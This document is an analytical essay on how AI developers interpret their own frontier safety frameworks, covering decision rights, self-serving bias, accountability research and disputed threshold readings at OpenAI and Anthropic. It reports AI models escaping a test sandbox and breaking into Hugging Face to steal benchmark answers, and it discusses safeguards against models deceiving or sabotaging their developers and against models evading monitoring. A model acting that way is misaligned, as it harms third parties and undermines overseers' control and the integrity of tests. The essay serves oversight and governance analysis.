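# What holds an AI developer to a fair reading of its own safety commitments

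## What do AI developers promise, and who decides what the promise means?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states publicly which capabilities of its models would be dangerous and what it will do once a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example that September. METR's later survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counted twelve developers with such a policy. The best known are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Anthropic still describes its policy as voluntary, though lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute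 GovAI.

The company that makes a safety promise also mostly decides what the promise means, whether a model has reached the danger level and whether the protections are good enough. This leaves room for a self-serving reading, one that favours the developer's interests more than the text, its purpose and the evidence support. Such a reading can be unintentional, because a team that has worked for a year towards a release may sincerely find an ambiguous test result reassuring.

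### How a framework works

A framework starts from a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the developer should have stronger protection. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The developer runs evaluations (tests and other measurements) to see how close a model is to the threshold. If the model reaches it, the developer must have safeguards in place. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), access controls, bounties for finding ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model. Someone then decides whether to keep training the model, use it inside the company,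 release it or hold it back.

The early commitments were close to mechanical rules. OpenAI's 2023 framework graded models on a four-step risk scale, as MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reported. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or lower. The first version of Anthropic's policy required a pause if safeguards fell behind capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

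Anthropic has moved a long way from that design. In October 2024 it replaced pre-specified tests with a duty to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. It made this change because fixed tests can miss new risks or trigger too early, and because the best tests changed too often for a board to approve them in advance. Those reasons seem sound to us as far as they go. Since version 3.0 (February 2026), its policy no longer lists the controls that future models will need. Instead, it describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about its risks, as a recommendation to the whole industry that Anthropic cannot promise to follow alone. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check a "strong argument" the way they can check whether a listed control is missing.

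### One threshold, from test to release

OpenAI's handling of a model named Astra in 2026 illustrates this sequence. The Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) summarises the Critical threshold. A model is Critical if, with tools and no human involved, it can find and build working exploits for unknown software flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and run a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development, whatever its release plans, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

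On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, based on recent internal evaluations and expert assessments. It extended its monitoring to all use of Astra that involved tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), when the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

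OpenAI had said it "cannot rule out" that Astra meets the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra*, which the company published on 1 September after further tests, concludes that it does. By late October OpenAI had released a second Critical model, the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra, to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, with the protections it had built for Astra.

OpenAI acted here on a suspicion, before it had a firm finding, which is the opposite of a self-serving reading. It is harder to tell how much credit the framework deserves, because OpenAI might have paused after a public break-in even without a written threshold. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both that incident and the Astra evidence as background to the new measures.

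### Where judgement enters

Someone has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Under OpenAI's definition, that decision depends largely on what counts as "many" and "hardened", and a test score alone does not settle either. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to be precise, even for a developer that tries. Models meet this threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

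Anthropic gives a worked example of the doubling. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years of progress packed into one would give 9 × 9 = 81 times. To apply the threshold, the company must estimate how fast progress would be without significant help from AI, then judge how much of any speed-up comes from automation rather than extra staff or chips. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

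Whether the safeguards suffice is even more open to interpretation. Anthropic acknowledges that parties may differ greatly on what counts as good risk mitigation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, objects that the sections on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI has since turned to safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. In September 2026 it called them an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify its practices, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported.

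Even when a clause's meaning is settled, the developer must also decide whether it covers a particular case. OpenAI's duty to halt development applies to a model that reaches the Critical level. The duty could have applied to Astra from 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule that level out, or only from 1 September. If the earlier date is right, any further development of Astra in August complied only if OpenAI had already specified its Critical safeguards.

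Anthropic's rule on outside review raises a similar problem. The company must obtain an outside review of a risk report (its periodic written assessment of the overall risk from its models) if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Anthropic itself decides whether the first condition holds. The second holds if any one of four parties judges that it does: the chief executive, the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body of trustees separate from the board) or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. The officer is an Anthropic employee whose listed duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so the policy does at least name its interpreter.

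The developer can also change the text of its commitments. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in roughly the first seven months of 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four since May 2024. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, much of which dates to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In late October, Help Net Security still used the Critical definition from the April 2025 version, and no finished replacement has appeared since.

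We don't think frequent revision is suspicious in itself, because models change quickly and some revisions add constraints. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and to approve the choice of reviewer. But revision is awkward because thresholds can move while models approach them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updates to two thresholds since the previous report, for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons.

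### Readings, breaches and amendments

A reading applies the existing text to a case, a breach departs from the text, and an amendment replaces it. Anthropic's record has an example of each.

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold then called AI R&D-4, roughly the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. This was a matter of interpretation, and Anthropic (2026) admitted on its page of policy updates that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A different answer would have obliged the company to write an affirmative case on the risks from models that pursue goals of their own. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, which made the determination less consequential.

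In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had breached its own policy by finishing a round of evaluations three days after the required three-month interval had run out. The lapse was trivial, and as far as we can tell the company reported it unprompted. But Anthropic itself judged that the risk was minimal, and it then extended the interval to six months in an amended policy.

It can be hard to tell whether a developer has interpreted, amended or broken its policy. In the same review, Anthropic reported that it had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with tests it considered better, without updating the policy. It listed this as a shortfall but noted that the policy was ambiguous about whether the swap required an update. Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1, of April 2026, as mostly clarifications, but wrote in the changelog that the new wording of the automated-research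 threshold "involves some substantive changes". The distinction matters because an amendment at Anthropic needs the board's approval, while an interpretation needs only the Responsible Scaling Officer's.

### Who holds which decision

The table sets out decision rights under the newest public texts known in December 2026, supplemented for OpenAI by accounts of its practice.

| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) |
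|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Internal experts, who draft the risk report | Internal teams | Internal teams |
| Who advises | Staff; usually trusted outside experts; formal outside reviewers in some cases | Safety Advisory Group | Outside parties, where Google DeepMind finds it required or appropriate |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Management | Google, by internal judgement |
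| Who can overrule | Board and Trust must both approve when marginal risk plays a major role; otherwise they receive the decision afterwards | Board committee oversees; the 2023 text gave the board a veto | No outside body identified |
| Who may amend | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves in consultation with the Trust | OpenAI, which is rewriting the text | Google DeepMind |

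In Anthropic's row on overruling, "marginal risk" means the risk its models add to what rivals' models already create, rather than their total risk. The board and the Trust have a say when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on that comparison with rivals. Anthropic does not specify who judges whether the comparison plays a "major role", so presumably the officer who interprets the rest of the policy decides.

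OpenAI has changed its review arrangements without changing the text of its framework. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the 2025 framework has the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, make recommendations and management decide. In late July 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had assessed the most severe risks, and divided the work on biological and cyber risks among other teams, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian report that relays the Financial Times. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee, but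 this wording leaves open which determinations will be.

Google DeepMind's column is the least specific. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, finds that the April 2026 update improves the framework overall. But it calls the new governance section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### What a constraint needs

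At all three companies, the people who make the routine decision work for the developer. Directors, employees, investors, rivals, outside reviewers and courts may still restrain them. How far any of these can hold a developer to a fair reading depends on what that party can see, what it wants and what it can do.

To hold a developer to a fair reading of its safety commitments, a party needs to see the test results and the reasoning behind a decision, early enough to act on them and without heavy editing. It also needs the right incentives, because a party that profits from a quick release has reason to accept a generous reading even when it sees everything. And it needs power, which can range from a veto down to the ability to publish a complaint. A party may have a lot of one of these and almost none of another.

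Anthropic's rules, for example, give outside reviewers the risk report with only legally necessary redactions, although the company may divide the sections among several of them. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements if they reveal nothing confidential. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily approve the report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic then has up to a week to send it to the reviewers. The reviewers have 30 days to comment but cannot reverse the decision.

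## Why might a developer read its own commitments too generously?

The people who apply a safety framework can read it too generously without knowing it, because their job biases them toward one answer. They can also do it knowingly, because a promise that was easy to make can become very hard to keep once a model reaches the threshold. The prospect of a penalty may deter someone who knows a reading is too generous, but not someone who sincerely believes it is fair, because that person doesn't expect to be penalized.

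### Bias without intent

Economists studying why negotiations fail came across unintended bias. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments, some of them on legal disputes. In the legal experiments, researchers randomly assigned people to be plaintiff or defendant and had them read extensive material about the case. People's views of a fair outcome still leaned towards their own side. The bias made negotiations more likely to break down, and when the researchers reduced it, fewer broke down.

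Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information, so giving both sides more information would not necessarily remove it. They also report a field study that found the same bias among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which were negotiating for real stakes. The effect can be sizeable even when nothing is at stake. In a simpler experiment, people were asked what would be fair pay for someone who had worked longer than a colleague. Those who imagined being the longer worker gave an average of $35.24, about 16% more than the $30.29 average from those who imagined being the colleague.

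Auditors are closer to the position of a developer's safety staff, because they apply a written standard to cases it does not settle. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five hypothetical problems of this kind. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor.

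The gap of eight percentage points is modest, and the difference in the auditors' own valuations was in the same direction but not statistically significant. However, the two groups differed only in their instructions about a fictional client. These auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they had signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. Years of experience made no difference to the results, and it did not help significantly if auditors worked out the right accounting themselves before deciding whether to accept the company's version.

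Moore and colleagues then tested whether money caused the bias. They put 112 members of the public into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, to negotiate the sale of a company. Each agent also wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. The instructions asked for complete impartiality, and agents earned a bonus if they came within $3 million of the value set by a panel of accounting and finance professors. The panel's value was $14 million, but sellers' agents put the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Some agents received a flat fee and gained nothing by favouring their side, but how agents were paid did not significantly affect the size of the bias. In a further experiment, agents who had never met their buyer or seller were not significantly less biased than agents who had spent a few minutes getting to know theirs.

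The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but they underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts'. In the further experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were right.

The participants were volunteers who played a role for one session, so we can infer little about a professional safety team from the size of their bias. The direction of the bias is still worrying for a developer that relies on its own staff. If taking a side is enough to produce the bias, much of it might remain even if the people who judge whether a threshold has been met had no bonuses or shares. An employee also has a longer and closer tie to one side than any of these participants had. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor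 Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the gradual version of this process "moral seduction", in which professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

### A promise that grows expensive

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when the person who made it will prefer to abandon it when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. A promise to pause AI development has this structure. The developer gains goodwill from regulators, recruits and the public as soon as it makes the promise, but has to pause only if a model reaches the threshold. By then the developer may have a finished model, waiting customers and a rival about to release something similar.

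A developer in that position can break the promise, amend it or find a reading under which it doesn't apply. A breach is embarrassing, and an amendment is harder to get approved than an interpretation. Much of the pressure is therefore likely to fall on interpretation, and above all on the finding that a model has not crossed the threshold.

Holden Karnofsky has described that pressure from inside Anthropic. He worked with METR in 2023 on the idea of safety frameworks, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its safety policy, and led the rewrite that became version 3.0. In a personal account of February 2026, he wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of models crossing the higher thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research within two years. Staff generally understood the policy to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers once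 that happened. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect would be similar.

Declaring that a model had crossed one of those lines could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company and, in his view, would have done little for the public. He thought there was enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough, though he doesn't think Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls.

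Karnofsky's account of the pressure is good evidence, because he was close to the decisions and the admission does not flatter his employer. It does, however, support his argument that Anthropic should drop the commitment that caused the pressure. His statement that the calls were reasonable may well be right, but it deserves less weight, because he was judging a process he had taken part in, and the agents in the valuation experiments were poor judges of their own bias.

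By contrast, Anthropic read an earlier threshold strictly. In May 2025 it switched on stronger protections, meant for models that might help novices make chemical or biological weapons, because it felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The protections took work from many teams and sometimes blocked legitimate customers, but the company could put them in place and carry on. With much the same people, it felt strong pressure over other thresholds, where the consequence was a pause.

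Version 3.0 eased the pressure by removing the pause. Karnofsky expects this to make honest risk reports easier to write, which is plausible, since a developer has less reason to understate a risk when the finding no longer triggers anything drastic. The price is that an honest finding also obliges the company to do less. (Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the wider case for and against rigid commitments.)

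### When a generous reading pays

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, helps show what outside pressure would have to achieve. Suppose a generous reading brings the developer a benefit B, for instance from releasing an AI model several months earlier. Let p be the chance that a competent judge sees the evidence behind the reading, and q the chance that this judge, having seen it, can act and finds the reading unreasonable. Let L be the developer's loss if that happens, for instance from a forced withdrawal, a fine or lost customers. The expected loss is p × q × L, and the developer expects to gain from the generous reading whenever B is larger.

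Take B = $500 million and L = $2 billion. The table varies the other two quantities.

| p: a competent judge sees the evidence | q: the judge can act and finds the reading unreasonable | Expected cost (p × q × L) | Result for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | $120 million | Gains $380 million |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | $480 million | Gains $20 million |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | $320 million | Gains $180 million |
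| 0.8 | 0.8 | $1.28 billion | Loses $780 million |

With these numbers, the generous reading stops being profitable once p × q exceeds 0.25. Because the two chances multiply, a large improvement in only one of them may not be enough. The generous reading remains slightly profitable if a reviewer sees nearly everything but can do little, or if a director can object but profits from the release. Penalties can make up for weak scrutiny only if they are much harsher. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, L would have to exceed about $8.3 billion.

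The model treats the developer as one person, but the manager who wants the release may not be the one who faces the consequences if a judge objects. The model also counts harm to the public only to the extent that it increases L.

Its most serious gap is that it assumes someone is calculating. A team that has talked itself into a generous reading will also believe that any sensible judge would agree, so it will put q close to zero. Suppose the true values are p = q = 0.8 but the team thinks q is 0.02. It then expects a cost of 0.8 × 0.02 × $2 billion = $32 million, when the real figure is $1.28 billion. Raising L would do little to deter a team that is sure a judge would agree with it. A financial incentive to be accurate didn't remove the bias of the agents in the valuation experiments.

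A competent judge with enough power is still useful in such a case, because the judge can correct a reading that the threat of correction did not prevent. But correction comes late and depends on the judge finding the error. It would be better if expecting scrutiny made people think more carefully in the first place, and psychologists have tested when it does.

### When does having to answer to someone help?

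Having to justify a judgement sometimes makes people think harder about it and sometimes only makes them argue harder for it. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, separated these effects in an experiment in which 325 people gave their views on four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered in confidence. Others expected to justify their views to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before committing to a position, and half wrote them down afterwards.

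The researchers scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity, meaning how far a person recognised different considerations and connected them. Among people who wrote before taking a position, those who expected to face someone of unknown views averaged 2.05, against 1.56 for those who answered in confidence. Those expecting to face someone seem to have anticipated objections from several directions. Among people who had already taken a position, the effect reversed, with averages of 1.39 and 1.64 respectively. These people used their effort to justify what they had said. Participants who knew the other person's politics and had not yet taken a position moved their stated views towards that person's.

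More complex thinking is not necessarily more accurate, and all of these averages are near the bottom of the scale. Still, the pattern remains a good summary of a much larger literature. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect, do not know what that audience thinks, and do not feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done. He said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

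In studies where accountability worked, people made better-calibrated probability estimates and took evidence against a favoured hypothesis more seriously, according to *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011). Where it failed, people became more defensive, put more into projects that were already going badly and were more easily persuaded by plausible but bad arguments. Tetlock and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers were most likely to put further resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

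In laboratory studies, people who must justify how they reached a decision usually judge better than people who must answer only for how it turned out. This result would be useful for AI safety, where a catastrophe would come too late to learn from, but Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, doubt that it carries over to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which procedures the evaluators approved of, so they had to think broadly. In a company with well-known norms, staff can satisfy an evaluator by following the accepted procedure, even if it is poor. *Do the Right Thing*, a simulation of a copy meeting with staff from several advertising agencies, also found that accountability could lead participants to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate.

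The usual arrangement at an AI developer meets these conditions poorly. Safety staff answer mainly to executives, who they know want to release the model. Anthropic's outside reviewers ordinarily see a risk report only after the company has a position to defend. Staff know in advance that reviewers may read the report, but the 1989 experiment suggests that this isn't enough. The participants who became defensive also knew from the start that they would have to justify themselves, but unlike the others, they wrote down their reasoning after choosing a side. To benefit from the prospect of review, a developer would need its staff to write out the case for and against a threshold finding before anyone had settled on the answer or a release date.

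There is still some sign that expecting to explain a decision to outsiders restrains people inside a developer. Anthropic published a report on its stronger protections in 2025, and Karnofsky writes that when colleagues later considered changing those protections, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He thinks this discouraged changes that would have raised the risk. This is one insider's impression, but he describes people thinking about an outside reader before making a decision, which is when the experiments suggest it helps.

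### Is the flexible reading often the right one?

Departing from the literal text of a commitment is not always a sign of bias. Developers wrote their commitments about models that did not yet exist. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares them to the first version of a software product, which a company releases early and improves as it learns. He notes that they are often vague and thinly justified, and that good evidence about some risks may not be available until models that pose them exist. Holding a developer to the exact wording may therefore mean holding it to a bad guess. For example, Anthropic's rule on testing intervals made an evaluation three days late count as a breach, which made nobody safer.

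Strict rules can also lead people to satisfy the wording and defeat the purpose. Tetlock and Mellers cite the food company H. J. Heinz, where division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying for services before receiving them, which cost the company money. Karnofsky fears that staff who find a safety requirement unreasonable may similarly meet its letter rather than its spirit.

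Flexibility is different from self-serving bias, but a literal reading can be self-serving too. On the narrowest reading, OpenAI's duty to halt development did not apply to Astra until the company had concluded that the model was Critical. The rule's purpose is to have protection in place before the danger arises, which favours the broader and more demanding reading. A fair reader would follow a rule's purpose, whether that means relaxing a rule that has turned out to be pointless or extending one that has turned out to be too narrow.

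One rough test of a developer's claim to be reading its commitments flexibly in good faith is whether its flexible readings ever go against its interests. Anthropic's May 2025 decision did, and so did OpenAI's early precautions over Astra, but neither company was facing a pause of several years. Applying the test also requires seeing the decisions that suited the developer, including those it never announced because it found that no threshold had been crossed.

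Even if a safety framework has to be flexible because the science is young, the developer need not be the one who chooses how to read it. Vague wording leaves more room for judgement, and the experiments found bias precisely in the cases that the standards left open. Flexibility therefore strengthens the case for having someone without a stake in the release check the reading.

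## Which readings have been disputed, and what happened?

Critics have publicly challenged how OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic read or handled their own safety frameworks. Nobody has the job of settling these disputes before a model is released, so the developer's reading usually stands unless the developer changes it. The best-documented dispute is over three words in a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

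### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, the lower of its two thresholds. When OpenAI uses models at that level on a large scale inside the company, it requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model works against its developers, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

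The requirement appears in the table's safeguards column with no further condition. In the neighbouring column, which describes the risks, OpenAI explains that a model able to bypass the company's sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, weaken the company's control over every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without human direction.

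OpenAI reads the condition in the risk column as a limit on the safeguards column. In a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, the company said it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous and could suggest that the safeguards applied whatever the model's autonomy. It said it had meant them to apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did.

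The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework, as Beatrice Nolan of Fortune reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the text ambiguous, and said that OpenAI appeared to be claiming ambiguity rather than admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

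The text favours the critics' reading, though not overwhelmingly. In the safeguards column, the same entry limits the safeguards against misuse to external deployment, so OpenAI could have added a condition about long-range autonomy there too. A separate table also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity entry also required long-range autonomy, it would add little to that rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critical commentary from 2025, said that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. That reading carries some weight because it predates the dispute, but the "probably" suggests that the text already seemed somewhat ambiguous in 2025.

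OpenAI's better argument is about the purpose of the safeguards. If the danger arises only when a model can act alone for a long time, safeguards would achieve little for a model that cannot. But OpenAI can rely on this argument only if it can tell whether a model has that ability, and it admitted that it had no robust evaluation of long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of how well models complete tasks on the command line. A company spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

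OpenAI also applied two standards of proof in the same document, which is hard to defend. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. It also had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, but treated that lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. Caution about cybersecurity called for protections against outside misuse, which OpenAI had ready for the launch. The same caution about autonomy would have called for internal protections that it had not finished. It had monitored internal use for five months, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

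The two abilities also overlap. A model can qualify as High by automating cyber operations from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets, and OpenAI wrote that it could not rule this out. A model that could do this without human direction would come close to OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, although that definition also covers tricking people where an attack requires it. According to the system card, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model and found it still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This makes a confident finding of no long-range autonomy look weak, but it does not prove the critics right, because hunting for software flaws over many hours is not the same as running an attack.

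OpenAI maintained its reading and did not withdraw the release. It promised to make the intended meaning more explicit in a future version of the framework, but had not published that version when the next dispute began in July. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### Were the models that attacked Hugging Face already Critical?

The break-in at Hugging Face reopened the February argument and started a second one. According to Nolan, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached the Critical threshold. They had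 worked independently over a weekend and combined several exploits for unknown flaws. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have Critical-level safeguards before going further.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. In August, OpenAI said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In September, it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which implies that the unreleased model from the attack never received that label. OpenAI had already deactivated the unreleased model by then, according to Fortune (2026).

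Johnston conceded that the wording is open to dispute. One route to Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels", and he was unsure whether those used against Hugging Face would qualify. For example, a model might have to show that it could take deep control of an operating system. But a model can also reach the threshold if, given a high-level goal, it plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, and the July attack looks closer to that.

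OpenAI could still have argued that the attack did not cross its highest threshold. Hugging Face may not have been a "hardened" target in the intended sense. California also alleges that about 700 agents took part, and it is unclear whether the threshold, which describes what "a model" can do, covers hundreds of copies working together. Both points are reasonable, and explaining either would have helped outsiders understand how OpenAI applies the threshold. In July, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that if the attack did not cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works.

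The models had also worked on their own for days, which made the February reading harder to maintain. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were, now that at least one OpenAI model clearly had long-range autonomy. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol.

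The critics' reading might not have prevented the attack, because the disputed rule covers large-scale internal deployment and the agents escaped from an evaluation, which may fall outside it. OpenAI later reported that, in retrospective tests, the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the agents. If so, the company had effective safeguards but had not applied them where these models were running. The attack, rather than the criticism in February, appears to have changed OpenAI's practice. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, but under consumer-protection and public-nuisance law (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

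### How cautious was the Astra decision?

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the clearest case of a developer interpreting vague words against its own interest. The evidence OpenAI published on 1 September concerned only a few systems. On a test built from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, Astra found and used two more flaws that were previously unknown. Working with experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

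OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and so took on the duties that come with it. The first route to Critical requires such exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, so a developer that wanted to avoid those duties could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not many.

Those duties proved manageable, partly because of how OpenAI read them. The duty to halt development lasts only until OpenAI has specified Critical-standard safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI announced stricter security controls and paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them. This fits the wording if the new controls counted as the specification, since safeguards can be specified before they are installed and tested. It fits the rule's purpose less well, because a safeguard that has been specified but not installed does nothing to contain a model. That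 may be why OpenAI went further than the narrowest reading required and paused the activities that did not yet meet the new controls.

OpenAI reported that the precautions substantially delayed its research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing used for the model runs it covered. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

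Still, the Critical finding did not itself delay the release. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the finding. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and it released the model two days later, as its *Safety overview* (2026) records. The test results behind that judgement were encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the July attack, Sol without its production safeguards went after off-limits systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI designed these tests, ran them and decided what result was good enough.

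OpenAI may have treated Astra differently from the models in the July attack because complying was less disruptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so a Critical finding would have cast doubt on a product that customers were using. Astra had not been released, so OpenAI could put safeguards in place first and comply without a long halt, as Anthropic did when it switched on protections in May 2025. There is also an innocent explanation, since Astra was much better than Sol at writing exploits.

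### Google and xAI: does the rule cover this product?

The disputes at Google and xAI were about which products a rule applied to. Both cases come from Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. It is The Midas Project's account of its own findings, and it selects failures and presents them from the critics' side.

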